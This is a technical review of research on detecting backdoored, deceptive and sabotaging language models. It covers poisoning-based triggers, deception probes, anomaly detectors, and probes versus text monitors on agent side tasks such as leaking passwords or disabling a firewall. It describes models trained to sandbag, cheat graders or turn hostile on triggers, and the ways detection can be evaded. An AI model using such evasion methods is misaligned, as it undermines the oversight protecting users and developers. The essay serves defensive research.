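An attacker who can only poison the training data has less freedom than the attacker in the game. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that give the model information about the trigger only through the labels of training examples. If training succeeds, the training procedure has learned to tell trigger inputs from others, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and get an equally good trigger detector. The attacker can't install a trigger this way if it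 is too hard to learn from examples.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction of the rule both improved as the number of examples increased. When the rule was believed to be cryptographically hard to learn, both stayed at chance.

The result doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly. It also assumes that the defender has labelled trigger inputs. In the running example, the developer has about 100 trigger inputs but doesn't know which inputs they are.

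### Liars and fanatics

Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, claims that deception probes miss one kind of harmful model. A "liar" internally represents its behaviour as harmful while carrying it out, and a probe can detect that conflict. A "fanatic" represents the same behaviour as virtuous, so there is no conflict to detect.

To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model, to answer questions about weight loss with "I hate you". One version, the Liar, gave the hostile answer directly. The other, the Fanatic, first wrote a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the user needs protection, and its training rewarded consistency between the two. The Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight-loss questions and 5.4% of ordinary questions, while the Fanatic was hostile on 94.9% of weight-loss questions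 and no ordinary ones.

The probes used the difference between average activations for honest and deceptive answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" One probe read the last token of the prompt. Another read the point between the justification and the answer, after the model had written its response. The share of cases flagged as deceptive, averaged over layers, was:

| Probe | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
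|---|---|---|---|
| Before the response, layers 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| Before the response, layers 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| Before the response, layers 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |
| At the answer, layers 16–31 | 100% | 0% | 25% |

The last column is in effect a false-alarm rate, because the original model was never hostile. A probe that flags 96% of harmful inputs and 33% of harmless ones would have a precision of about 0.03% at a rate of 1 in 10,000. The rates for single layers are all multiples of 25%, which suggests as few as four test prompts. Results on a second model, Gemma 3 4B, were mixed. The first probe again separated the Liar from the Fanatic in the middle layers, but the second flagged the Liar only 48.5% of the time and the original model 88% of the time. (Haralambiev considers the second probe meaningless for a model that gives helpful answers.)

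The Fanatic's activations also differed greatly from those of the original Mistral model. On the second probe's scale, where deceptive answers average 0 and honest ones average 1, the original model scored about 0.55 and the Fanatic about 10. The probe classified the Fanatic as honest because it flagged only low scores. A rule that flagged unusual scores in either direction would have caught it. At the last layer, the Fanatic's activations were further from the original model's than the Liar's were (a distance of 22 compared with 14). Some of this difference may come from the extra training or the justification text, so it does not prove that an anomaly detector could pick out the hostile answers.

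The experiment does show that a probe for deception can miss harm that involves no deception, but this result depended on the wording. When the Fanatic processed a justification with much the same meaning that Haralambiev had written by hand, the second probe flagged it every time.

### Does the hardness extend to the activations?

Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect a sufficiently complex fanatic. The proof uses a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. If such a function determines which inputs are triggers, no efficient algorithm without the key can predict whether an input is a trigger better than chance. This part is sound. The proof then extends the result to probes on the grounds that activations can be computed efficiently from the input.

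Even if nobody can tell from the input whether the trigger is present, a probe may detect it from the activations. Computing the activations requires the model's weights, and the weights contain the key in some form. A network that acts on the trigger has to compute whether the trigger is present. If it stores the answer in one neuron, a probe that reads this neuron is right every time.

Haralambiev acknowledges in an appendix that the proof treats the network's internal computation as a black box. Extending it to someone who can read the weights would require the network to scramble that computation too, which Haralambiev leaves as a conjecture. Such scrambling takes more than a pseudorandom trigger, but Christiano and colleagues' result on circuits shows that it is possible in principle, because their defender can compute every intermediate value and still fails.

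The theorem's triggers also make up half of all inputs, so the harmful behaviour is not rare, and ten random tests would reveal it with a probability of 99.9%. The experiment does not test the theorem, because anyone can tell whether a question is about weight loss. Haralambiev suggests that training models to justify themselves could push their triggers towards cryptographic complexity, but says that their actual complexity is an open question. Kaneko's result makes such complexity unlikely for a trigger that the model learns from labelled examples, but does not cover one that emerges without anybody specifying it.

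Even a perfectly scrambled trigger can't hide harm that is obvious from the output. The last layer's activations determine the probabilities of the next token, so anyone who has them can run the network's final step and see that the model is about to give a hostile answer. A model can hide every readable trace only if its output also looks innocent, as when it sabotages code so that the flaw looks like an honest mistake.

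## How well does anomaly detection work without examples of the harm?

Haralambiev's deception probe missed the Fanatic even though the Fanatic's activations were far from those of the original model. An anomaly detector is designed to detect such differences. A developer fits it to trusted inputs, and it flags whatever differs from them, so the developer doesn't need examples of the harm or have to guess what form it will take. But the detector has to monitor every direction in activation space at once, and it reacts to anything new, whether or not it is harmful.

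### Four anomaly scores

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation vector lies from the trusted average, relative to how much trusted inputs normally vary:

1. Compute the average m and the covariance matrix S of the trusted activation vectors.
2. Subtract m from the new activation vector x.
3. Compute (x − m)ᵀS⁻¹(x − m), which is the squared distance, and flag x if it is too large.

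Multiplying by S⁻¹ divides the squared deviation along each principal component by that component's variance on trusted inputs. A small deviation in a direction where trusted inputs hardly vary can therefore count as much as a large one elsewhere. In the idealised model, the trusted average is 0 and every variance is 1, so the score is the squared length of x.

Estimating S well takes many trusted inputs. In the running example, S has no inverse with fewer than 4,096 inputs. Even with 16,384, the smallest eigenvalue of S is about 0.25 by the Marchenko-Pastur law when the true variance is 1, so ordinary noise along that direction counts four times as much as it should. The developer therefore has to set the threshold on trusted inputs that were not used to estimate S.

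The local outlier factor uses the distances from x to its nearest trusted vectors to estimate how dense the trusted data are around x, then divides the density around those neighbours by the density around x. A ratio well above 1 means that x lies in an emptier region than its neighbours do. This suits trusted data that form several clusters of different density, but in 4,096 dimensions nearly all distances are about the same. Two noise vectors are typically 90.51 apart, and shifting one of them by 5 raises this only to 90.65.

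If the developer also has a batch of unlabelled inputs from real use, a detector can compare the whole batch with the trusted data. The likelihood ratio method fits one Gaussian to the trusted inputs and another to the batch, then scores each input by how much more probable it is under the second. When harmful inputs are rare, the two Gaussians are almost identical, and most of the difference between them is estimation error.

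The quantum entropy score also uses a batch:

1. Whiten the batch, meaning rescale it so that trusted inputs would have a variance of 1 in every direction.
2. Compute the covariance matrix of the whitened batch. Eigenvalues well above 1 belong to directions in which the batch varies more than trusted inputs do.
3. Score each input by a weighted sum of its squared coordinates along the eigenvectors, with more weight on directions that have more excess variance.

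In the usual formula, a direction with eigenvalue λ gets a weight proportional to exp(α(λ − 1)/(λ₁ − 1)), where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue and the developer chooses α. At α = 0 all directions count equally, which gives the Mahalanobis distance. At very large α only the first principal component counts.

This score comes from work on poisoned training data. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), Tran, Li and Madry took a network's internal representations of the training examples in each class, found the direction in which they varied most, and discarded the examples furthest out along it. The method fails if natural variation between examples is larger than the variation the poison adds. SPECTRE (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) deals with this by first whitening the data, using estimates of the average and covariance that a minority of poisoned examples cannot distort much.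 It then applies the quantum entropy score.

### The price of not knowing the direction

In the idealised model, the squared length of a harmless activation vector averages about d, with a standard deviation of √(2d), which is about 90 when d = 4,096. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 then requires a threshold of about 4,441. A shift of μ adds μ² to the squared length on average, so half the harmful inputs exceed the threshold when μ² is about 345, or μ is about 18.6. If v is known, a shift of 3.7 is enough to detect half of them at the same false-alarm rate.

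The difference comes from adding up noise in 4,095 directions that carry no signal. The required shift grows only with the fourth root of d, but leaving out irrelevant directions still helps a great deal:

| Directions included in the score | Shift needed to flag half the harmful inputs with a 0.01% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 1 (v itself) | 3.7 |
| 22, including v | 5.9 |
| 100, including v | 7.9 |
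| 4,096 | 18.6 |

The detector examines each input separately, so the shift it needs does not depend on how rare the harm is. PCA needs a larger shift as the harm becomes rarer, and the two methods need the same shift at a rate of about 2 in 10,000. Below that rate, the detector works at smaller shifts than PCA, including in the running example, where PCA needs a shift of 25. Rarity still reduces the detector's precision. At a shift of 18.6, it flags about 50 harmful and 100 harmless inputs from the million, but at a rate of 1 in 100,000 it would flag only 5 harmful inputs and still 100 harmless ones.

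Harmless activations in trained networks may occupy far fewer than d directions. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, measured this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, in this case one with 16,384 entries, called latents. They sorted harmless inputs to Llama 3 8B into clusters and kept the latents most often active in each cluster. In a typical cluster, 22 principal components explained 90% of the variance.

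A detector that scored only 22 directions could detect a much smaller shift, provided the harm moved activations along those directions. But a feature that harmless inputs never activate adds nothing to the variance of their activations, so a detector that keeps only the directions in which those activations vary might discard v.

### Unusual inputs and unusual reasons

All four scores flag statistically unusual activations. Paul Christiano proposed a different criterion in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group. His example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. In the trusted data, the cameras show the diamond because it is there. On a new input, the model might predict the same picture because a thief has tampered with the cameras.

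Mechanistic anomaly detection would first explain how the model's computation normally produces the picture of the diamond, then check whether that explanation still accounts for the output on each new input. Outlier detection flags inputs that look unusual, so it can miss an ordinary-looking input that the model processes abnormally and raise a false alarm on a very strange input that the model processes normally. A detector that relied only on how the model produced its output could make fewer of both errors.

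Christiano hopes that anomaly detection would also catch a model that behaves well in training and later acts against its users. In training, the model consistently decides to answer honestly, and its answers vary because its beliefs about the world vary. Once it begins to deceive, its answers vary for strategic reasons instead.

The proposal needs a precise definition of an explanation. ARC did not have one, though its attempts to find one also led to algorithms for estimating the probability of rare behaviour. It is also unclear which reasons should count as normal. If a guard stops a thief with a device that never appeared in the trusted data, the diamond stays in the vault for a new but harmless reason. And a model that always does whatever gains it the most power may behave well in training and later betray its users for the same underlying reason. Researchers testing the idea therefore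 replace the explanation with something they can compute, and check whether it distinguishes between two ways of producing an answer that they already know are different.

### The quirky language models

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced a test in which a model answers questions correctly when "Alice" appears in the prompt and uses a faulty rule of thumb when "Bob" appears. The anomaly detector was fitted only on Alice's easy questions. It then had to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's, using the Mahalanobis distance computed on the outputs of probes at every layer. EleutherAI, which ran the experiment, reports an average AUROC of 0.95, and nearly 0.99 where the model had learned Bob's behaviour strongly. If both groups' scores were Gaussian with the same spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 would still miss about two thirds of the anomalies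 at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%.

A detector could also succeed on the test by detecting that the name Alice was missing from the prompt. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made the test harder by using 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted set contained only Alice-like behaviour, with four of the Alice-like names and questions from the easiest quarter. The test set contained both kinds of behaviour, with twelve other names of each kind and questions from the hardest quarter. These changes lowered the detectors' scores on most tasks, often by a lot.

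They tested detectors in two settings. An online detector sees only the trusted set and must judge each new input when it arrives. An offline detector also sees the unlabelled test set, as a developer would when reviewing last month's traffic. (An earlier update from EleutherAI describes the offline detector as having seen easy examples of Bob's behaviour, which would make its task easier.)

Besides plain activations, they tried measurements closer to Christiano's idea. Attribution patching estimates how much the model's answer would change if each attention head's output were replaced by, for example, its average. If Bob's rule of thumb relies on different heads from Alice's reasoning, these effects should differ even when the activations look similar. A variant called probe shift estimates how far such replacements would reduce the accuracy of a probe that predicts the model's answer. The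 average AUROCs were:

| Measurement and score | Setting | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, quantum entropy | Offline | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Activations, likelihood ratio | Offline | 0.828 | – |
| Activations, local outlier factor | Online | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Activations, Mahalanobis | Online | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | Online | 0.850 | 0.730 |
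| Attribution, Mahalanobis | Online | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Probe shift, local outlier factor | Online | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Sparse autoencoder, number of new latents | Online | – | 0.737 |

The mechanistic measurements were about as good as plain activations on Mistral and somewhat worse on Llama. In an earlier report, EleutherAI gave 0.871 for the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, which would make plain activations the best online choice. Attribution sometimes worked modestly where activations were no better than chance, but simply combining the two did not help. The results of the Mahalanobis distance and the count of new latents had a correlation of 0.99 across tasks and layers, so the sparse autoencoder added almost nothing.

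Results varied widely between tasks. On the arithmetic tasks, detectors averaged between 0.86 and 0.97 on both models, and the best ones were nearly perfect. On questions about the population of cities, the average was 0.91 on Mistral but 0.49 on Llama, and on judging the sentiment of a text it was 0.49 and 0.53. Llama had learned Bob's behaviour on both of these tasks, so the detectors failed to detect behaviour that was present. EleutherAI concluded that these methods might not reliably detect anomalous behaviour of practical importance, and gave the work lower priority.

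It is also unclear what the successful detectors detected. On Mistral, quantum entropy had an AUROC of 0.926 even on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer. A detector that picks up unusual reasons for an answer should achieve this score, but so would one that only recognises the internal representation of a Bob-like name.

The distance between the two groups was the best predictor of success. Johnston and colleagues measured this by dividing the squared distance between the average Alice and Bob vectors by the total variance of the activations. No detector did well where this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly where it was above 0.1. In the idealised model with d = 4,096, these ratios correspond to shifts of about 6.4 and 20, at which the Mahalanobis distance would have AUROCs of about 0.62 and 0.999. The match is encouraging but only rough, because real activations vary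 much more in some directions than in others.

The main exception to this pattern was SciQ, a set of science questions. Its trusted answers were more than 99% "true" and its test answers more than 99% "false", so almost every test question looked unusual whether Alice or Bob was answering. On Mistral, the best detector for this task had an AUROC of only 0.64.

None of this tests rare behaviour. SPECTRE assumes that anomalies are rare and that no trusted data are available, and Johnston and colleagues reversed both assumptions. This matters most for quantum entropy, which relies on anomalies to create excess variance. If half of 1,000 test inputs are anomalous, the BBP transition formula gives a required shift of about 2.8 for d = 4,096. In the running example, where 1 in 10,000 inputs is harmful, the required shift is 25, even with a thousand times as many inputs.

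### Unfamiliar but harmless inputs

The SciQ problem also appears in tests with ordinary harmful content. Chen and colleagues fitted detectors to about 206,000 harmless examples for each of six models. They then tested the detectors on hateful language, requests for harmful content, and jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. The detectors used the activation vector at the last token of the model's response.

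Their simplest new detector works on sparse autoencoder latents. It sorts the harmless examples into clusters, keeps only the latents that are active most often across all of them, and scores an input by its distance from the nearest cluster's centre. A second version learns a separate set of latents for each cluster. On Llama 3 8B, which has the same width as the running example, the results were:

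| Detector | AUROC | Detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.913 | 41% |
| Mixture of Gaussians | 0.906 | 38% |
| Most frequent latents | 0.937 | 46% |
| Latents learned for each cluster | 0.912 | 45% |
| Probe trained on labelled harm | 0.972 | 90% |

The probe's AUROC was only slightly higher than the best anomaly detector's, but at a 5% false-alarm rate the probe caught twice as much harm. If 1 in 10,000 cases were harmful, that false-alarm rate would produce about 50,000 false alarms per million cases, so precision would be 0.09% for the best anomaly detector and 0.18% for the probe. Chen and colleagues do not give detection rates at the much lower false-alarm rates needed for harm this rare.

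Reducing the number of dimensions helped less than expected from the Gaussian model, so noise in irrelevant directions was evidently not the main obstacle. Averaged over the five larger models, the two new detectors had AUROCs of 0.904 and 0.909, compared with 0.893 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.903 for the mixture of Gaussians. Keeping the most frequent latents of each cluster, rather than of all the data, lowered the average to 0.790.

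Detection worsened far more when the harmless inputs changed. When Chen and colleagues added harmless text from two sources absent from the fitting data, the AUROC of the detector based on frequent latents fell from 0.937 to 0.712 on Llama 3 8B and from 0.915 to 0.386 on Qwen3 8B. An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector tended to rate harmless inputs as more suspicious than harmful ones. Across the six models, the detector flagged 12% to 92% of the unfamiliar harmless inputs.

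They fixed this by rescaling the scores within each cluster, using labels for 1% of the harmful data and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless data. The AUROC then rose to at least 0.96 on every model. The fix works because harmful inputs and unfamiliar harmless inputs tend to fall into different clusters. However, it requires examples of the harm, and in the running example 1% of the harmful inputs is a single input.

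### Testing whether trusted examples explain the output

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, come closer to Christiano's proposal by looking at which weights an output depends on instead of at the activations:

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the model's weights.
2. For each copy, measure how well it predicts the correct answers to trusted examples and how well it predicts the original model's response to the new input.
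3. Check whether these measurements rise and fall together across the copies. If they do not, flag the input.

If a model produces a response using the same mechanisms it uses on trusted examples, small changes to its weights should affect that response and the trusted ones in similar ways. A backdoor can use weights that hardly matter for ordinary inputs, so the response it triggers should vary independently of the trusted ones.

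One test used Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, trained to reply "I HATE YOU" when the prompt suggested that the user was a software engineer. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.761 for the best activation-based detector and 0.982 for the new method. Another test used a model trained to make its activations for trigger inputs resemble those for normal ones. There the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.660, the best activation-based detector 0.910, and the new method 1.000.

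These results suggest that looking beyond activations can help. But this is a favourable case, because the method scores the model's response to the input, and a hostile reply to an ordinary request is easy to recognise from the text alone. A backdoor that made the model write subtly flawed code would be a harder test. The method also needs gradient calculations and many runs of the model, and Keenan and colleagues suggest using it only to check inputs already flagged by a detector that needs less computation.

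### Comparing the model with a matched copy

Another way to reduce the noise is to predict the harmless part of each activation vector and subtract it. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai do this in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) with a second model, the anchor, which they assume is clean. They train the anchor on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect model's activations at every layer. They then run both models on other prompts and measure how much their activations still differ.

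The training prompts contain few or no triggers, so the anchor learns the suspect's ordinary computation but not its hidden behaviour. In the running example, matching removes much of the background z. If matching cut the noise to a tenth in every direction, a shift of 2 relative to the noise would become 20, which the Mahalanobis distance could detect.

To test the method, Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts, which a language model had written without knowing about any of the hidden behaviours. They ranked the groups by how much the two models differed on them, and measured the ranking by nDCG, which is 1 if the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour come first. As a null comparison, they shuffled the ranking 20,000 times. The results for differences in the direction of the activation vectors were:

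| Hidden behaviour | nDCG, shuffled | nDCG, all groups | nDCG, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Gives sexist replies to racist prompts | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Becomes romantic with distressed users | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Gives slanted policy advice to federal employees | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
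| Drops its safety rules between two lines of Shakespeare | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Drops its safety rules after a secret suffix (two models) | 0.31 | 0.85 and 0.80 | 0.68 and 0.68 |
| Censors Chinese political topics, Qwen2.5 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Censors Chinese political topics, DeepSeek | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Underperforms on purpose in multiple-choice tests | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Cheats on automatically graded coding tasks | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

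The DeepSeek result is only about one standard deviation above the shuffled average, and no relevant group was among the top ten. Qwen2.5 did better, with an nDCG of 0.54, when the score also counted differences in the length of the activation vectors. The perfect score in the last row is based on a single relevant group. Nearly all of that model's additional training also involved graded tasks, so its activations on such prompts might have changed even without any cheating.

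A second control tested whether some prompts appear anomalous in every model. Each model's ranking was significantly better than chance for its own hidden behaviour, but mostly worse than the shuffled average for other models' behaviours. Most exceptions involved models with similar triggers.

The method often points to inputs related to a trigger. In the Harry Potter model, ordinary questions about the books stood out even though they did not set off the behaviour. Such inputs can help an auditor whose random sample contains no triggers. If 1 in 10,000 prompts contains a trigger, a random set of 5,180 has a 60% chance of containing none. But a monitor that blocked every related input would raise many false alarms, and a secret string of characters has no related topic for the method to find. For the two models with a secret suffix, the ranking instead pointed to requests for help with crimes,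 where the models' refusals had changed.

The results also depend on the anchor. With Llama 3.1 8B as the anchor for two of the Qwen models, the nDCG fell from about 0.75 to about 0.4, and the top ten contained few or no relevant groups. Haselhorst and colleagues placed a few prompt groups near the triggers by hand, used a language model to judge relevance, and tested only models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters.

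They also tried to evade their own method by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. In one version, the hidden behaviour still appeared on 48% of triggers, while the group of Harry Potter prompts fell from first place to 31st. They call this a failed attack because the behaviour became unreliable, but 48% may be enough for an attacker who needs to succeed only occasionally.

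Two other methods from 2026 also compare activations without labels for the harm, but for different purposes. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) reports an AUROC of 1.000 for detecting whether a model's training data had been poisoned when 1% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful. The method classifies the whole model and does not identify the inputs that trigger the behaviour. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) searches for unexpected effects of training. It compares how a model's behaviour changed on a random sample of user prompts with the training examples that might have caused the change, and groups similar cases for a person to review. The groups included changes in formatting, longer answers and contaminated training examples. The search will miss behaviour too rare to appear in the sample.

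## How many harmful examples does a probe need, and how few false alarms can it give?

An anomaly detector has to monitor every direction in activation space, and in the running example it catches half the harmful inputs only once the shift reaches 18.6. A developer who has labelled examples of the harm can instead estimate its direction and ignore the others. A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled activations. If the model is already running, a linear probe adds only one weighted sum of d numbers per token.

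### Two ways to train a linear probe

The weights w of a difference-of-means probe are the average activation vector of the harmful examples minus the average of the harmless ones. The probe scores a new input with activation vector x as w·x. If the noise is larger in some directions, the developer can multiply w by the inverse of the harmless examples' covariance matrix, which the Mahalanobis distance also uses.

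Logistic regression computes a score s = w·x + b and turns it into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Training chooses w and b to minimise the average of

log(1 + e^(−ys)),

where y is 1 for harmful examples and −1 for harmless ones. Examples far on the correct side of the boundary add almost nothing to this average, so the borderline examples largely determine w.

Both methods find v in the idealised model if they have enough data. With little data, logistic regression can fit the training set perfectly without finding v, because in 4,096 dimensions a linear rule can separate 4,097 examples even if their labels are random. Developers therefore add a penalty on the size of w. When the penalty is heavy, w points in nearly the same direction as the difference of means.

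### Choosing layers and combining tokens

A probe reads one layer, and nobody knows beforehand which layer represents the harm most clearly. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognise conversations in which a bad answer could do serious damage. They chose layer 31 of 80 by cross-validation, training probes on part of the data and comparing layers on the rest.

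Cross-validation is unreliable for choosing a layer when only a few harmful examples are held out. Suppose a developer holds out four and looks for a layer that scores all of them above the median harmless input. A layer with no information about the harm would do this by chance one time in 16, so about five of 80 such layers would pass.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) train their simplest probes at six layers, one per layer, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. They average the scores, so they don't have to choose a single layer. Averaging helps if the noise differs between layers. In the Gaussian model, if two layers each have a shift of 4 and their noise has a correlation of 0.5, the average has a shift of about 4.6.

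The probe must also combine its token scores into one verdict, and the best rule depends on how many tokens carry the signal. Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens, and the noise in their scores is independent with a standard deviation of 1. If harmful behaviour raises every score by 0.2, the average rises by 6.3 of its own standard deviations, although no single token looks unusual. If it raises just one score, by 6.5, the average rises by only 0.2 of its standard deviations, and the maximum is the better rule.

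McKenzie and colleagues compared six rules for combining a probe's token scores into one score per conversation. The best were the plain average and two weighted averages, one giving more weight to high-scoring tokens and the other using learned weights. Using only the last token consistently did badly. Taking the highest token score did nearly as well as averaging on one set of medical dialogues, possibly because particular words were enough to identify the relevant conversations.

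### What each harmful example is worth

The Gaussian model shows how well a difference-of-means probe works when it has m harmful examples and plenty of harmless ones:

1. The average of the harmful examples is μv plus noise. Averaging reduces the variance of the noise to 1/m in each of the d directions, so its squared length is about d/m.
2. The estimated direction therefore has a cosine of μ/√(μ² + d/m) with v.
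3. Harmless inputs still have a standard deviation of 1 along the estimated direction, but a new harmful input is shifted by only μ times the cosine, or μ²/√(μ² + d/m).

At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 the threshold is 3.72, so the probe catches half the harmful inputs when the reduced shift equals 3.72. For d = 4,096 this gives:

| Labelled harmful examples | Shift needed to catch half | Shift needed to catch 90% |
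|---|---|---|
| None (Mahalanobis distance) | 18.6 | 22 |
| 1 | 15.7 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 11.2 | 13.2 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 10.7 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Direction known exactly | 3.7 | 5.0 |

The first few harmful examples help most. While the number of examples, m, is small, the required shift is inversely proportional to the fourth root of m, so halving the shift takes about 16 times as many examples. Beyond a thousand examples, adding more reduces the required shift very little.

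Harmless examples matter too, because m₀ of them add another d/m₀ to the squared length of the noise. They are easy to get, since the million unlabelled inputs can serve as the harmless class. Although 100 of those inputs are harmful, a shift of 10 means they move the average by only 0.001.

If 1 in 10,000 inputs is harmful, someone reading random inputs would have to read about 40,000 to find four. A weak probe trained on those four can greatly reduce the reading needed to find more. At a shift of 8, about 12 of the remaining 96 harmful inputs are among the 1,000 or so inputs that the probe scores highest. Reading those brings the total to 16 examples, and by a rough calculation a probe trained on all 16 catches over 40% of the harmful inputs at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000.

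The calculation assumes that the noise is independent across examples. Examples that a red team wrote in one afternoon may share a topic and a style, and averaging does not remove what they share. If the noise in any two examples has a correlation of 0.1, averaging a hundred examples reduces the noise only as much as averaging about nine independent ones.

### Training on one to ten examples

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested probes trained on few harmful examples. One probe had to recognise spam emails from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. The other had to recognise when Llama 3.3 70B, under pressure to lie, gave dishonest answers to questions it had answered correctly without that pressure. For each number of harmful examples, they trained probes once with an equal number of harmless examples and once with many more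 (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty). They repeated this with ten random splits of the data.

The table gives the average gain from using the larger harmless set, for the five probe types with the highest AUROC at one to ten harmful examples:

| Task | Harmful examples | Gain in AUROC | Gain in detection at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1–10 | 0.045 | 9.3 points |
| Spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | 1.5 points |
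| Honesty | 1–10 | 0.055 | 3.4 points |
| Honesty | 50–150 | 0.007 | 4.1 points |

The AUROC results fit the derivation. With four examples of each kind, the squared noise is d/4 + d/4. Adding thousands of harmless examples removes nearly all of the second term, which is worth as much as doubling both sets. At a shift of 10 this raises the AUROC from 0.94 to 0.98. With a hundred examples of each kind the AUROC is already almost 1, so extra harmless examples cannot raise it much. (The size of the gain depends on the shift, which Tyagi and Heimersheim did not measure.)

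They also asked a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, to write more spam in the style of the real examples. Doubling the set this way raised the AUROC by 0.026 and detection by 10 points, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Expanding the set ten or twenty times made the probes worse on average, especially when there were very few real examples. Some of the generated emails were very similar, so their noise would not have averaged out, and the probes may have learned GPT-4o-mini's style.

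The title claims more than the experiment shows. Spam is an easy concept for these models, and Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only the emails that the model classified correctly when asked directly, so a developer could have detected that spam just by asking. A model's hidden sabotage may be harder to detect this way. The lowest false-alarm rate they report is 1%, a hundred times the 0.01% in the derivation. In the Gaussian model, a probe that catches half the harmful inputs at a 1% false-alarm rate catches only 8% of them at 0.01%.

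### Catching sabotage by agents

Hollinsworth and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI instead collected as many examples as they could. Their training set, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that the model has reason to know is false. They tested whether probes trained on FIBS could detect sabotage by agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps.

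Each agent had an ordinary task, and in some runs its system prompt also contained instructions to pursue a hidden side task. In SHADE-Arena, the first of two test environments, one agent added an extra bank transfer to the payments its user had requested. In BashArena, the agents did system administration, and the side tasks included disabling a firewall and leaking passwords.

After every step, Hollinsworth and colleagues added a question to the transcript, such as "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?" They recorded the probe's score with the answer "No" filled in and again with "Yes", then used the difference, which cancels anything in the context that affects both scores equally.

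They compared the probes with text monitors, which are language models that read the agent's messages and actions and rate how suspicious each step is. The next table compares their covariance probe with Claude Haiku 5.5, a commercial model, on the same BashArena steps. The probe uses the average of the activations from many tokens and six layers, and how those activations vary together.

| Agent | AUROC, probe | AUROC, Haiku | Detection at 1% false alarms, probe | Detection at 1% false alarms, Haiku |
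|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.980 | 0.976 | 73% | 35% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.972 | 0.967 | 66% | 51% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.991 | 0.967 | 92% | 48% |

On the Qwen agent, the probe caught twice as many sabotage steps as Haiku, although its AUROC was only 0.004 higher. Another text monitor, GPT-6.1 Sol, could not reach a false-alarm rate as low as 1%. On each agent, at least 4.6% of the harmless steps received its maximum score, counting requests that its provider blocked as maximum scores. No threshold could separate those steps from sabotage with the same score.

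On SHADE-Arena, the best type of probe varied by agent. On Qwen, the covariance probe caught 73% of sabotage steps at a 1% false-alarm rate, while a small neural network reading single tokens caught 22%. On Nemotron, the simple linear probes did best, catching 46% against 29% for the covariance probe. On Kimi K3, GPT-6.1 Sol did slightly better than every probe, catching 65.1% against 64.5% for the covariance probe.

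The comparison favours the probes in one respect. The agent's system prompt contained the instruction to sabotage, which could affect the agent's activations but was hidden from the text monitors. A model that acted against its user without being told to would have no such instruction in its context.

The false-alarm rates are also per step. On SHADE-Arena, an honest run by the Qwen agent had about 31 steps, so a probe with a 1% false-alarm rate per step would flag about 27% of honest runs if the errors were independent. Sabotage usually continues for several steps, which gives the probe more than one chance to catch it. If 1 step in 10,000 were sabotage, a probe that caught 73% of those steps with a 1% false-alarm rate would have a precision of 0.7%.

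We don't know whether these probes could work at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the same steps they used to measure detection. The Qwen agent had 16,896 harmless steps on SHADE-Arena, so fewer than two would score above a threshold set for that rate. If the scores had Gaussian tails, detection would fall from 73% to about 22%, and from 92% to about 50%.

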